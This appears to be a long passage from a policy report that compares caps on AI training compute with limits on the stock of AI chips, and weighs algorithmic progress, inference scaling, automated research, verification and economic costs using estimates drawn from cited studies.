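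### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates come from comparing existing models, whose developers were increasing compute and improving their methods at the same time. To separate the two effects, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without well-known innovations and measured how much compute each innovation saved (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Together, the innovations made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

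The exception was the transformer, the design behind current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Its advantage grew with scale, from 7.9× at an easy performance target to 29× at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the compute of notable models in 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360× since 2012, or about 2.1× a year. The transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and both save more compute in larger training runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period might be only 20×, or about 1.3× a year.

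If this is right, a fixed cap would weaken more slowly than the historical rates suggest, because much of the measured progress came from using the same few inventions at larger scale. Once compute stopped growing, those inventions would give no further gains, and developers would need new ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. However, their largest LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and they extrapolated to about 100,000 times as much compute. They also left out reinforcement learning and other advances since 2023.

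Better training data may explain much of the remaining progress. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) contrasts Llama 2, which learned mostly from ordinary web pages, with the later Qwen3, which learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by combining training methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. In runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Efficiency improved 1.57× a year when both changed together. Patel and Han caution that careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that their small runs would miss gains that appear only at scale.

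The table shows how long it would take, at each rate of algorithmic progress, for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP to become as effective as a run of 10²⁷ FLOP is today. These are the strictest and loosest caps in the draft agreements.

| Estimate | Annual gain | Years to gain a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small experiments | 1.57× | 15 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 2.1× | 9 |
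| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 6 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6× | 4 |
| MIRI, median for catch-up | 16× | 2.5 |

### Whether a chip limit slows research

If algorithmic efficiency (A) grows at the same rate regardless of how many chips researchers have, a stock limit weakens as fast as a training cap. If A triples each year, then after five years 100,000 H100s could do as much training as about 24 million could with today's methods, more than the world's stock at the end of 2025. The training time in a breakout would also fall by two-thirds each year.

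But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. A party with a million H100s running at half their peak rate could run about 31,000 experiments a year, each just below a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. With 10,000 H100s, it could run about 315. A training cap does not limit the number of experiments, but a low limit on the stock of chips would, and this would slow algorithmic progress if experiments are the main constraint on it.

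How much a limit on AI chips slows research into better algorithms depends on how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of compute by choosing and designing their experiments better. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the *elasticity of substitution*. Here, that is the percentage by which a firm raises its ratio of compute to staff when wages rise 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. An elasticity near zero means that research needs labour and compute in nearly fixed proportions, while one above 1 means that they can largely replace each other.

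The basic model gave an estimate of 2.58, which suggests that a party could largely overcome a chip limit by adding researchers. A second model assumed that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the firm's biggest training runs. It gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so adding researchers without more large experiments would achieve almost nothing. The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

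The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each firm and year, and no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments a firm could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

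In the second model, a training cap reduces the size of the largest permitted run, so the same chips can carry out more full-sized experiments. A million H100s could complete about 63 runs the size of Grok 4's in a year, or 500 times as many runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the number of full-sized experiments limits progress, a low training cap without a stock limit could speed up the search for methods that work well just below the cap.

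The cap would still stop anyone from checking which methods work above it. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A state that abandoned a cap would therefore have to spend some of its breakout time finding out which of its new methods worked at larger scale.

AI systems might eventually do the research, but they also run on chips, so a stock limit would restrict both the automated researchers and their experiments. Models of automated research don't yet fully account for this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that one such model counts only research labour, although experiments probably also matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI systems gradually taking over research tasks from people, but leaves a full account of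 compute's other roles to later work.

The Epoch AI author objects that such models also leave out the gains from training existing methods at larger scale. He expects a shortage of compute to constrain automated research strongly, though possibly not decisively. Better data, such as better practice tasks for reinforcement learning, might get around the shortage. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that shortages of data would slow automated progress but not prevent it from accelerating.

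A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most past innovations would not have happened if compute had stayed expensive, because researchers found them by trial and error. This is plausible, and it favours limiting the stock of chips over capping training runs, but only if the limit is low enough to make experiments scarce. Freezing the stock at today's level would leave researchers with as many chips as they have now.

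### Lowering the thresholds

An agreement could compensate for better methods by lowering its training cap each year:

**new cap = original cap ÷ A(t)**

If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years to remain equally strict. A single H100 running at half its peak rate could reach that lower cap in 48 days. At 6× a year, the cap would have to fall to 1.3 × 10²⁰, which the same chip could reach in a day and a half.

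Verification probably could not keep up with better algorithms. If algorithms improved 3× a year, Scher and colleagues could keep their two-year margin only by cutting the largest group of chips allowed to go unmonitored from 16 H100s to one within two and a half years. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and doubt that anyone could monitor them.

A high cap would give inspectors more time. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, needs three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. If the cap started at that level and fell threefold a year, by the end of the third year the same site could reach the cap in about six weeks.

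Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a measure stops working its *enforcement breaking point*. Tracking new chips and inspecting known facilities should reach it later than searching for hidden chips, because inspectors can deal with each chip or site individually, though costs would rise as more people became able to break the rules. Secret chip factories might also eventually become feasible, because a violation would need fewer or less advanced chips, but they would still be easier to find than the small data centres inspectors would already be looking for.

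Governments would also have to agree on how fast to lower the cap. If they assumed algorithms improved 3× a year and the true rate was 6×, the effective compute of permitted runs would double every year and be 32 times higher after five years. If progress was slower than they assumed, they would be banning harmless work.

An agency could monitor benchmark results and adjust the cap when the pace of progress changed. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling in the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations without acceleration. Such a signal might be enough to start an investigation, but it would be a poor basis for changing a treaty limit automatically.

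Lowering a stock limit at the same rate would mean dismantling two-thirds of all permitted chips every year. A party with 100,000 H100s would have about 410 left after five years. This would be easier to verify than a falling training cap because inspectors could watch the chips being destroyed. But it would take working chips from owners who had followed the rules, and it would not affect hidden chips, which become more useful as algorithms improve.

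### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues conclude that an agreement has to restrict research too, because developers could otherwise keep improving AI through better methods. They would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and exempt safe applications such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. The list of approved techniques for medium-sized runs would also help, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

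They concede that such restrictions are controversial and "normally a bad idea". Governments would have to keep track of scientists and decide which questions they may study, and could abuse those powers. Restrictions on publication could also make it harder for outside experts to judge how dangerous AI systems are.

Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development carries a much greater risk of authoritarianism, since one to ten people might control a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral oversight and transparency as safeguards, and point out that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. However, they compare the whole agreement with no agreement. They do not show how much safety the research ban adds to limits on chips and training, which governments would have to weigh against the loss of freedom.

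Enforcement is also difficult because a lot of AI research needs only a few ordinary chips, whereas nuclear weapons research eventually needs materials that governments control. The largest runs by Patel and Han used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the monitoring threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. An H100 can perform that many operations in under three hours. Much of the improvement Patel and Han measured came from selecting and cleaning text, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary data engineering. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noted that automated researchers could make many such improvements by trying different datasets. If they did, interviews with human scientists would reveal less about the research.

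Restrictions would work better against methods that need large tests, because inspectors could refuse to approve those tests. A small group might still discover a promising technique in secret, but without a large test it could not be sure the technique worked at scale. A low stock limit would also reduce the number of secret experiments a party could run, even if inspectors did not know what its researchers were studying.

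### Sudden leaps and methods that need little compute

Algorithmic progress can come in large jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. A similar discovery would let a training run capped at 10²⁴ FLOP match one that previously needed 7.2 × 10²⁴, before governments could agree on a new threshold. It would also let each hidden chip do the work of about seven, so a search that had previously found enough of them might no longer be adequate.

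Small experiments may not reveal a large algorithmic advance. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale can look modest, or even harmful, in a small model. Under a training cap, such a method might attract little attention until a state broke the agreement and tried it in a much larger run. The breakout could then be much faster than other governments had calculated. This is a reason to keep the number of available chips low even if everyone is complying with the cap.

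A different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would fail if such an approach succeeded, which is part of their case for restricting research before anyone finds one. Once a method that could run on a handful of chips became public, governments could not recall it, and any training cap or stock limit low enough to stop its use would have to cover ordinary computers.

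## Inference, post-training and automated research under each limit

Developers can make an existing model more capable without repeating its initial training. They can let it reason for longer before it answers, have many copies work on the same problem, or put it through a great deal of reinforcement learning. Of these, a training cap can cover only the reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found a similar gap in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's since-revoked executive order, whose compute thresholds place no obligations on inference.

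### What extra inference achieves

In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Improving results this way is called inference-time scaling, and researchers usually measure the extra work in tokens.

Two analyses compare test scores with the compute used to produce them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses the mathematics results that OpenAI published with o1 and compares two later models. Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026) groups public test results by the models' estimated training compute.

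| Benchmark | Difference in compute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 100 times more inference | Rises from about 20% to 80% |
| AIME | 100 times more reinforcement learning | Rises from about 33% to 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | A tenth of the training compute, 14 times the tokens | 70% in both cases |
| AA Long Context Reasoning (questions on long documents) | About a tenth of the training compute, 10 times the tokens | The same in both cases |
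| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | A model eight months newer, a ninth of the tokens | About 27% in both cases |

The AIME figures are the least certain, because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of its charts. The GPQA result comes closest to showing how much extra inference can make up for less training. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the score that models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, but the first token count is only about 14 times the second. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller still, because a smaller model performs fewer operations per token. If the larger models had about three times as many weights, the smaller ones needed only four or five times as much inference compute.

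These gains stopped beyond a certain number of tokens in every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, although that number has grown over time on most benchmarks. The benefit also varies by task. On a test of scientific programming, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much per additional token as the smaller gpt-oss-20b, but the smaller model gained more on a test of customer-service tasks.

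Running many copies of a model together is a newer way to use inference compute. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Ordinary products use far smaller groups. An Anthropic research tool that divides work among several agents uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as a chat, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*.

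It is unclear how far this can go. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mostly add speed and that their benefit on harder problems shrinks very quickly, though he would like more experimental data. Bug.hr's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian report, describes an experiment with a simple game in which each agent sees part of a flag and the group has to identify the country. Groups of 16 agents did best, and larger groups split into opposing camps. A game that requires consensus may be a poor guide to mathematics, where one correct proof is enough.

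### Ord's argument about training thresholds

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued early on in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the effects on regulation depend on whether developers spend the extra inference on serving users or on training better models. His revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), gives an example of the first case, in which a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The two training figures are the strictest and loosest training caps in the draft agreements, so enough inference could in principle erase the difference between them.

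Counting post-training would not solve this problem. Ord's post *How well does RL scale* estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1 per cent to the training compute of the first reasoning models. This training let the models make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer, and the longer chains produced most of the improvement. A cap that counted all the reinforcement learning would have included that 1 per cent but not the thirtyfold increase in inference.

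Ruiloba Portilla replies that models with more training compute score higher at any given inference budget, so a training cap still limits the best achievable performance. But Ruiloba Portilla mostly accepts Ord's exchange rate. At 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of training, cutting training compute by a factor of 1,000 would take about 16,000 times more inference. At the 14-fold rate from the GPQA results, it would take about 3,000 times more. Ord's figure of 10,000 lies between the two. Ruiloba Portilla and Ord disagree mainly about whether a small model can keep improving over such a wide range of inference compute before it plateaus.

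The available data can't settle this because there are few public results for any one combination of training compute, inference and release date. Most of those results come from science and mathematics tests with checkable answers. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and a filter selects the best. Ord accepts that current methods reach plateaus, and he doesn't recommend abandoning thresholds, because the most capable systems will probably still need a lot of training compute. He suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models post-trained for long reasoning. Regulators could also test what models can do with a lot of inference compute. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to take inference into account.

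Two other replies concern how expensive inference will be. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models may use more tokens because they are doing longer jobs. If a job takes a person ten times as long and costs a model ten times as much, the model is no less economical than before. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. This decline makes Ord's argument a more serious problem for a fixed training cap, since inference that only a rich company can afford this year may be routine in three years.

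### Inference that produces training data

In Ord's second case, developers use a model's slow, compute-intensive answers to train a successor that can give similar answers quickly. They then let the successor reason for longer, train another model on its improved answers, and repeat. Researchers call this *iterated distillation and amplification*.

The Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how effective the method can be. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search program ran the network thousands of times to look further ahead. The combination played better than the network alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search chose. It did this after every 25,000 games, or about 1,160 times over 40 days by Ord's calculation. The final network was rated 3,055 without search, about the level of a professional, and 5,185 with it. The best human players were rated in the low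 3,000s.

A game of Go has a clear winner, but many tasks for language models have no simple test of success. The process may also stall early or require ever larger models. In October 2025 Ord noted that no laboratory was known to have made it work for language models. The main change since then is lower cost. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the price of achieving a given score on a broad index of AI capability has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year. Estimates from the same data range from 27-fold to 32,000-fold, depending on how an outlier is handled. Cheaper reasoning makes training data cheaper to produce, but this does not show that anyone has completed the loop.

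A training cap restricts this second case only if it counts the inference that generates the data. Of the rules described earlier, Aguirre's would count all of that inference, while Erben and colleagues' rule would count it only when the data is tied to the model's current state, as in AlphaGo Zero. Under Scher and colleagues' per-run limit, many small rounds could again go undetected. If a developer divided 10²⁵ FLOP of training equally among 1,160 rounds, each would use about 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the draft's monitoring threshold, although the total is ten times its cap.

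A stock limit avoids these questions of definition because generating data and training on it both take time on the same chips. The limit slows the whole loop but does not stop it.

### How many copies a stock of chips can run

A training cap places no limit on how many copies of a permitted model a party runs or how long they reason. A stock limit bounds the two together:

**copies working at once = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy**

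Suppose each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and each copy of the model runs at 50 tokens a second, so that one chip serves 20 copies. Real rates vary greatly with the model and the length of the text, but these are plausible for a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token. At two operations per weight, producing 1,000 tokens a second would take 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of an H100's peak 8-bit rate.

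| Permitted stock | Copies at once | Tasks a day, 10,000 tokens each | Tasks a day, 1 million tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 200,000 | 86 million | 860,000 |
| 100,000 chips | 2 million | 860 million | 8.6 million |
| 1.7 million chips (about OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025) | 34 million | 15 billion | 150 million |

If each task takes 100 times as much reasoning, the same chips complete 1 per cent as many tasks, as Ord also points out. One copy would need over five and a half hours to write a million tokens. Sharing the work among 100 copies, if possible, would cut this to a little over three minutes, but a party with 100,000 chips could then handle only 20,000 tasks at a time. If new capabilities require this much inference, a stock limit considerably reduces their immediate effect on the economy.

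A stock limit does much less to restrict what a party can achieve on a few important problems. Ord suggests that someone might spend 100,000 times the usual inference on such a problem. If the usual amount is 10,000 tokens, the total is a billion. If many copies of the model could share the work, 100,000 chips could produce that in 10 seconds, and 100 hidden chips could produce it in under three hours. On the same assumptions, a group of 10,000 agents would occupy only 500 chips. A stock limit strict enough to prevent this would have to remove nearly all AI chips from use.

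A fixed stock of chips can also run more copies of a model as software improves. Better hardware accounts for part of the annual fall in cost that Epoch AI reports, and a ceiling on computing rate would partly limit that improvement. But if software alone cut the compute needed for a given task fivefold a year, after two years 100,000 chips could do as much of that work as 2.5 million can today.

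### How companies divide their compute

The effect of a cap on single runs depends on how much of a company's compute goes into them. As described earlier, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about equally between inference and research, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about one unit of training compute to four of inference. Both could be right if the ratio leaves out experiments. In that case, if inference took half of all compute, training would take an eighth and experiments three-eighths.

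A simple calculation also suggests that the largest runs take a small share of a company's computing capacity. Running at half their peak rate, 1.7 million H100-equivalents would complete 10²⁷ FLOP, the loosest proposed cap, in about a week. A company with that many chips could do four such runs a year and still have over 90 per cent of its capacity left for experiments, data generation and customers.

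Outsiders have to estimate these shares because companies do not yet publish verified figures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and let independent auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how this could work. Their example of a disclosure, which is illustrative and not based on measurements, has the following division:

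| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research and training that make models more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The 64 per cent includes experiments, data generation and AI agents that write code for the company. A cap on individual runs would not reduce any of this work. Lifland warns that if governments delay only the training runs, the other work will create a "software overhang", a store of improved methods that nobody has yet used at full scale. Capabilities could then jump when governments approve a large run, or a rival could steal the methods first. He therefore prefers to limit the total compute that companies use for AI research. A low stock limit would also slow the build-up of methods, unless companies cut only the compute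 that serves their customers.

### Automated AI research

Training caps are least useful once someone has a model that can do AI research. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before such a model exists. They concede that an agreement made later would have to control inference as well as training, since the model could discover more efficient algorithms that make up for hardware restrictions. Their draft agreement has no inference controls, which they say would be more invasive. In late 2025 they thought the draft would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but warned that better use of inference could weaken it.

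Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects automated research to bring much faster progress within a year or two. He adds that billions of highly capable agents could soon follow, in lectures published as Christiano (2026) in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. If each chip ran 20 copies, a billion agents would need 50 million chips, two and a half times the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's data. Freezing the world's stock of chips at that level could therefore prevent billions of agents from running at once, but would still allow about 400 million.

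Even a much lower ceiling would allow a great deal of automated research. Under the assumptions above, 100,000 chips could run 2 million automated researchers, or 20,000 if each needed 100 times as much inference to do good work. The lower figure is still comparable to the number of people who Scher and colleagues estimate have the skills for such research. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. If he is right, a stock limit would mainly slow routine research, and the number of copies would matter less than each copy's capability.

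Ord expects the first human-level systems to be expensive if they depend on heavy inference. They might at first cost more than human workers, which would give governments time to study them before they spread. That period could be short. In an example from Epoch AI, a task that initially costs $50,000 to do with an AI system would cost $500 two years later if costs fell at the fastest rate Epoch considers.

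Governments could instead forbid companies to use capable models for AI research, or make them wait before doing so. Inspectors would then need to know what the models were working on, which is harder than telling training from inference. Lifland explains that auditors enforcing a delay on internal use would have to separate a company's own work from its customers', and check that no customer was doing research on its behalf and that the company was not using a competitor's model. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that 15 already have some commercial technology behind them. None was adequate against a capable state running the models itself. Such rules may therefore work for companies under domestic law but would be weak protection in a treaty between rival powers.

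A stock limit requires much less information, but it takes compute from safety research and ordinary services. If a limit halved the chip stock of the company in Dean and Larsen's example, the company could maintain the compute it uses for customers, misuse checks and other research, and cut capability research by about two-thirds. Or it could keep most of its capability research and drop nearly everything else. The company would choose, and competition might push it towards the second option.

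The loss to safety research would matter most if AI systems could do much of that research themselves, since they would need many chips to do it. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone should rely on this. Early systems might be unable to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence, and systems that could solve it might already be too dangerous to trust. On that view, taking away their compute would do little harm to safety research. A developer that expects automated safety research to succeed would see the same limit as a serious obstacle. Even under a strict agreement, the models still in service would need compute for misuse checks.

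## Civilian and economic costs of each limit

The cost of a training cap is mostly the value of the better models that developers would otherwise have built. A stock limit can also make existing models scarcer, because it restricts the chips that run them. Scher and colleagues want their draft to preserve access to current AI applications, but they concede that it would mean giving up beneficial capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

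How much people would lose under a training cap depends on how much they could still gain from existing models. Semafor argues in a commentary on Plan A that current models could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, but that this would take more data centres. A training cap would let companies build those data centres, while a low limit on the stock of AI chips would leave too few chips to fill them.

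Nobody has a good estimate of what the better models prevented by a training cap would be worth. In scenarios that Wachter and Wachter calibrated to industry forecasts, AI could add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative economic growth by 2030. Existing models would account for some of that growth, so the cost of a training cap would be an unknown share of it.

### How a quota raises prices

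If an agreement fixes the number of chips while demand keeps growing, the price of using a chip rises until some buyers drop out. The size of the increase depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is constant and supply is fixed:

**new price ÷ old price = (growth in demand)^(1 ÷ elasticity)**

Growth in demand is the factor by which buyers would increase their use if the price did not change. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate the short-run elasticity of language model use at just above 1. The table uses 1.1 and two other values for comparison.

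| Elasticity | Price if demand doubles | Price if demand grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as high | 25 times as high |
| 1.1 | 1.9 times as high | 4.3 times as high |
| 2 | 1.4 times as high | 2.2 times as high |

If an H100 rents for $2 an hour when the quota begins and demand then doubles, the rent rises to about $3.76 at an elasticity of 1.1. A company that rents out 100,000 H100s all year collects an extra $1.5 billion for the same service. Across a frozen world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the windfall is about $300 billion a year. This money is a transfer from customers to chip owners. The loss to the economy as a whole is the value of the work that people would have done with AI at the lower price.

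The estimate by Demirer and colleagues is preliminary and measures how users respond to the price of a model's output. Chips are only part of the cost of that output, so demand for chips may be less elastic, which would make the price increase larger.

Users' bills might still fall, because better software reduces the compute each task needs. If software cut that compute to a fifth while demand doubled, the price of a chip-hour would rise about 2.2-fold under the quota, but the price of a task would fall by 57 per cent. With enough new chips to keep the hourly price constant, the price of a task would have fallen by 80 per cent. A stock limit could therefore impose a large cost that users hardly notice.

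A training cap would instead push compute prices down, because chips that would have been used for forbidden runs could do other work. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause?* (2026), a blog post by an investor, assumes that a strict pause would cut spending on training by 90 per cent, and predicts that cheaper compute would increase demand for inference. The effect would be much smaller if a cap stopped only the largest final runs, since these take a small share of the industry's compute.

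### Who bears the costs

| Group | Training cap | Stock limit |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Lose their largest runs and much of their lead, but can expand existing services | Must divide scarce chips between research and customers; gain a windfall on chips they own |
| Cloud customers | Wait longer for better models; may pay less for current ones | Pay more or use less |
| Hospitals and scientific users | Lose future models, and may need approval to train their own | Compete with richer buyers for compute |
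| Chip makers and their investors | Lose sales if demand for training chips falls | Lose sales directly, but may charge more per chip |
| Buyers of graphics cards | Almost no direct effect | No direct effect unless the limit counts their cards |
| Countries that own few chips | Can catch up with the cap but not exceed it | May remain short of chips permanently, depending on how the agreement divides them |

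Higher prices would affect some users of AI much more than others. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) divides buyers into four groups by how much their demand falls when prices rise. Demand falls most among independent developers, followed by consumer chatbots and then businesses that have built AI into their software. It falls least for medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and industrial robots, which need inference continuously. Under a quota, small developers would probably stop buying first, while a hospital that relied on AI for diagnosis would keep paying and have less money for other things. As the less flexible uses grow, the same shortage would raise prices more, as happens in electricity markets.

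A training cap would interfere little with most academic research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) compares the compute used for past innovations with possible caps and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This makes a cap less effective, but it also means many researchers could continue their work. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a university would have to put any cluster faster than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. The investor guesses that a pause would slow other high-performance computing by 15 per cent, because regulators would sometimes mistakenly restrict harmless work.

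### Chip makers and investors

The investor's model assumes that an international agency restricts the most powerful data centres for two years from the start of 2028 and makes AI progress five times slower. In the median case, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, immediately falls by 27.8 per cent.

| Sector | Immediate fall in value | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | 69% | 64% |
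| Chip makers | 56% | 50% |
| AI applications | 44% | 34% |
| Large cloud companies | 34% | 24% |
| Companies outside AI | 12% | 1% |

The assumption about training affects the result less than one might expect. The index falls by 22.2 per cent if a quarter of AI's near-term value depends on new frontier runs, and by 31.2 per cent if four-fifths does.

These figures are very speculative. The model assumes that investors in 2028 would otherwise expect economic growth to reach 30 per cent a year by 2040. One output implies that the AI sector would lose $840 trillion in value, almost 12 times the model's value for the entire index before the pause. A reader commenting on *Financial Costs of an AI Pause?* objects that the post seems to confuse the stock market with the economy. Money that leaves AI companies can move to the next most promising industry, and the lasting cost would come mainly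 from slower productivity growth.

A stock limit would also divide profits differently from a training cap. The AI Futures Project expects Plan A to cut AI companies' profits dramatically in the short run, mainly by slowing progress and making their algorithms public, while Nvidia continues to make large profits (*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*). Nvidia would do well because it could keep selling more chips. If an agreement halted chip production, the windfall would go to cloud companies that already owned chips, and manufacturers would have little left to sell.

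A moderate limit on production might suit manufacturers better. In the simple model above, halving sales at an elasticity of 1.1 would reduce revenue by only 6 per cent, and manufacturers would make half as many chips. They might therefore oppose a freeze but accept slower growth if the government let them keep the higher price.

### Countries that own few chips

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If that trend continues, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Most countries cannot afford to keep up with these rising costs.

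A low training cap would make the largest legal run cheap. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at half its peak rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $560,000, which nearly any government or large university could afford. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $560 million. But countries that already have models trained above the cap would keep them, so newcomers would compete against stronger models without being allowed to train above the cap themselves.

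The effect of a stock limit on poorer countries would depend on how the agreement divided the chips. If it froze current holdings, countries with few chips would have to rent from abroad at the higher price. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which foreigners own part of the computing hardware and the income from it leaves the country. A quota would increase that outflow. Dividing chips by population would help poorer countries, but the United States would have to give up most of its share.

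Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as a reason to join. Plan A promises a share of compute to "middle powers", countries less powerful than the United States and China. It predicts that by 2035 about ten AI companies, spread across three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. Both offers would be easier to make if the total stock of chips could grow, since nobody would have to give any up.

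### Tradable permits and the price of Plan A

Governments could collect the windfall by auctioning permits to own or make chips and letting holders trade them. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a scheme modelled on the European Union's carbon market. Riskier uses of compute would require more permits, and the auction revenue could pay for AI infrastructure and auditors in emerging economies. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) also favours tradable allowances, mainly to reward efficiency, and argues that the cost of compute has already marginalised academics and small companies. An auction alone would not help these groups, because they would be bidding against the world's richest companies. They would need free permits or part of the revenue.

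Plan A includes permits for chips and robots, and limits growth in the production of each to fourfold a year. In its scenario for 2032, the United States may have 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots. By then, permits are the main constraint, and a robot permit costs about $200,000. The revenue pays for a "citizen's dividend" of $45,000 per person. If all 80 million robots needed permits at that price, the permits would raise $16 trillion, roughly enough to pay the dividend to 340 million people. According to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037 in this scenario, so most people would depend on such payments.

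The investor who modelled a pause largely endorses the plan in *Plan A by AI 2040*, but he expects the robot limit to slow growth significantly and expects permits to cost more than $200,000. He also sees no obvious way to divide robot permits between China and the United States. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already had.

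Growiec and colleagues give a reason to share the proceeds. They expect compute and robots to become the main bottleneck for growth once AI can do all essential work, so the owners of that hardware would receive a growing share of all income. Ownership is already very unequal. They cite a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for shares in American public companies, on a scale where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything. They conclude that policies which spread capital income widely are the most likely to reduce inequality. A quota that left its windfall with the present owners would increase inequality.

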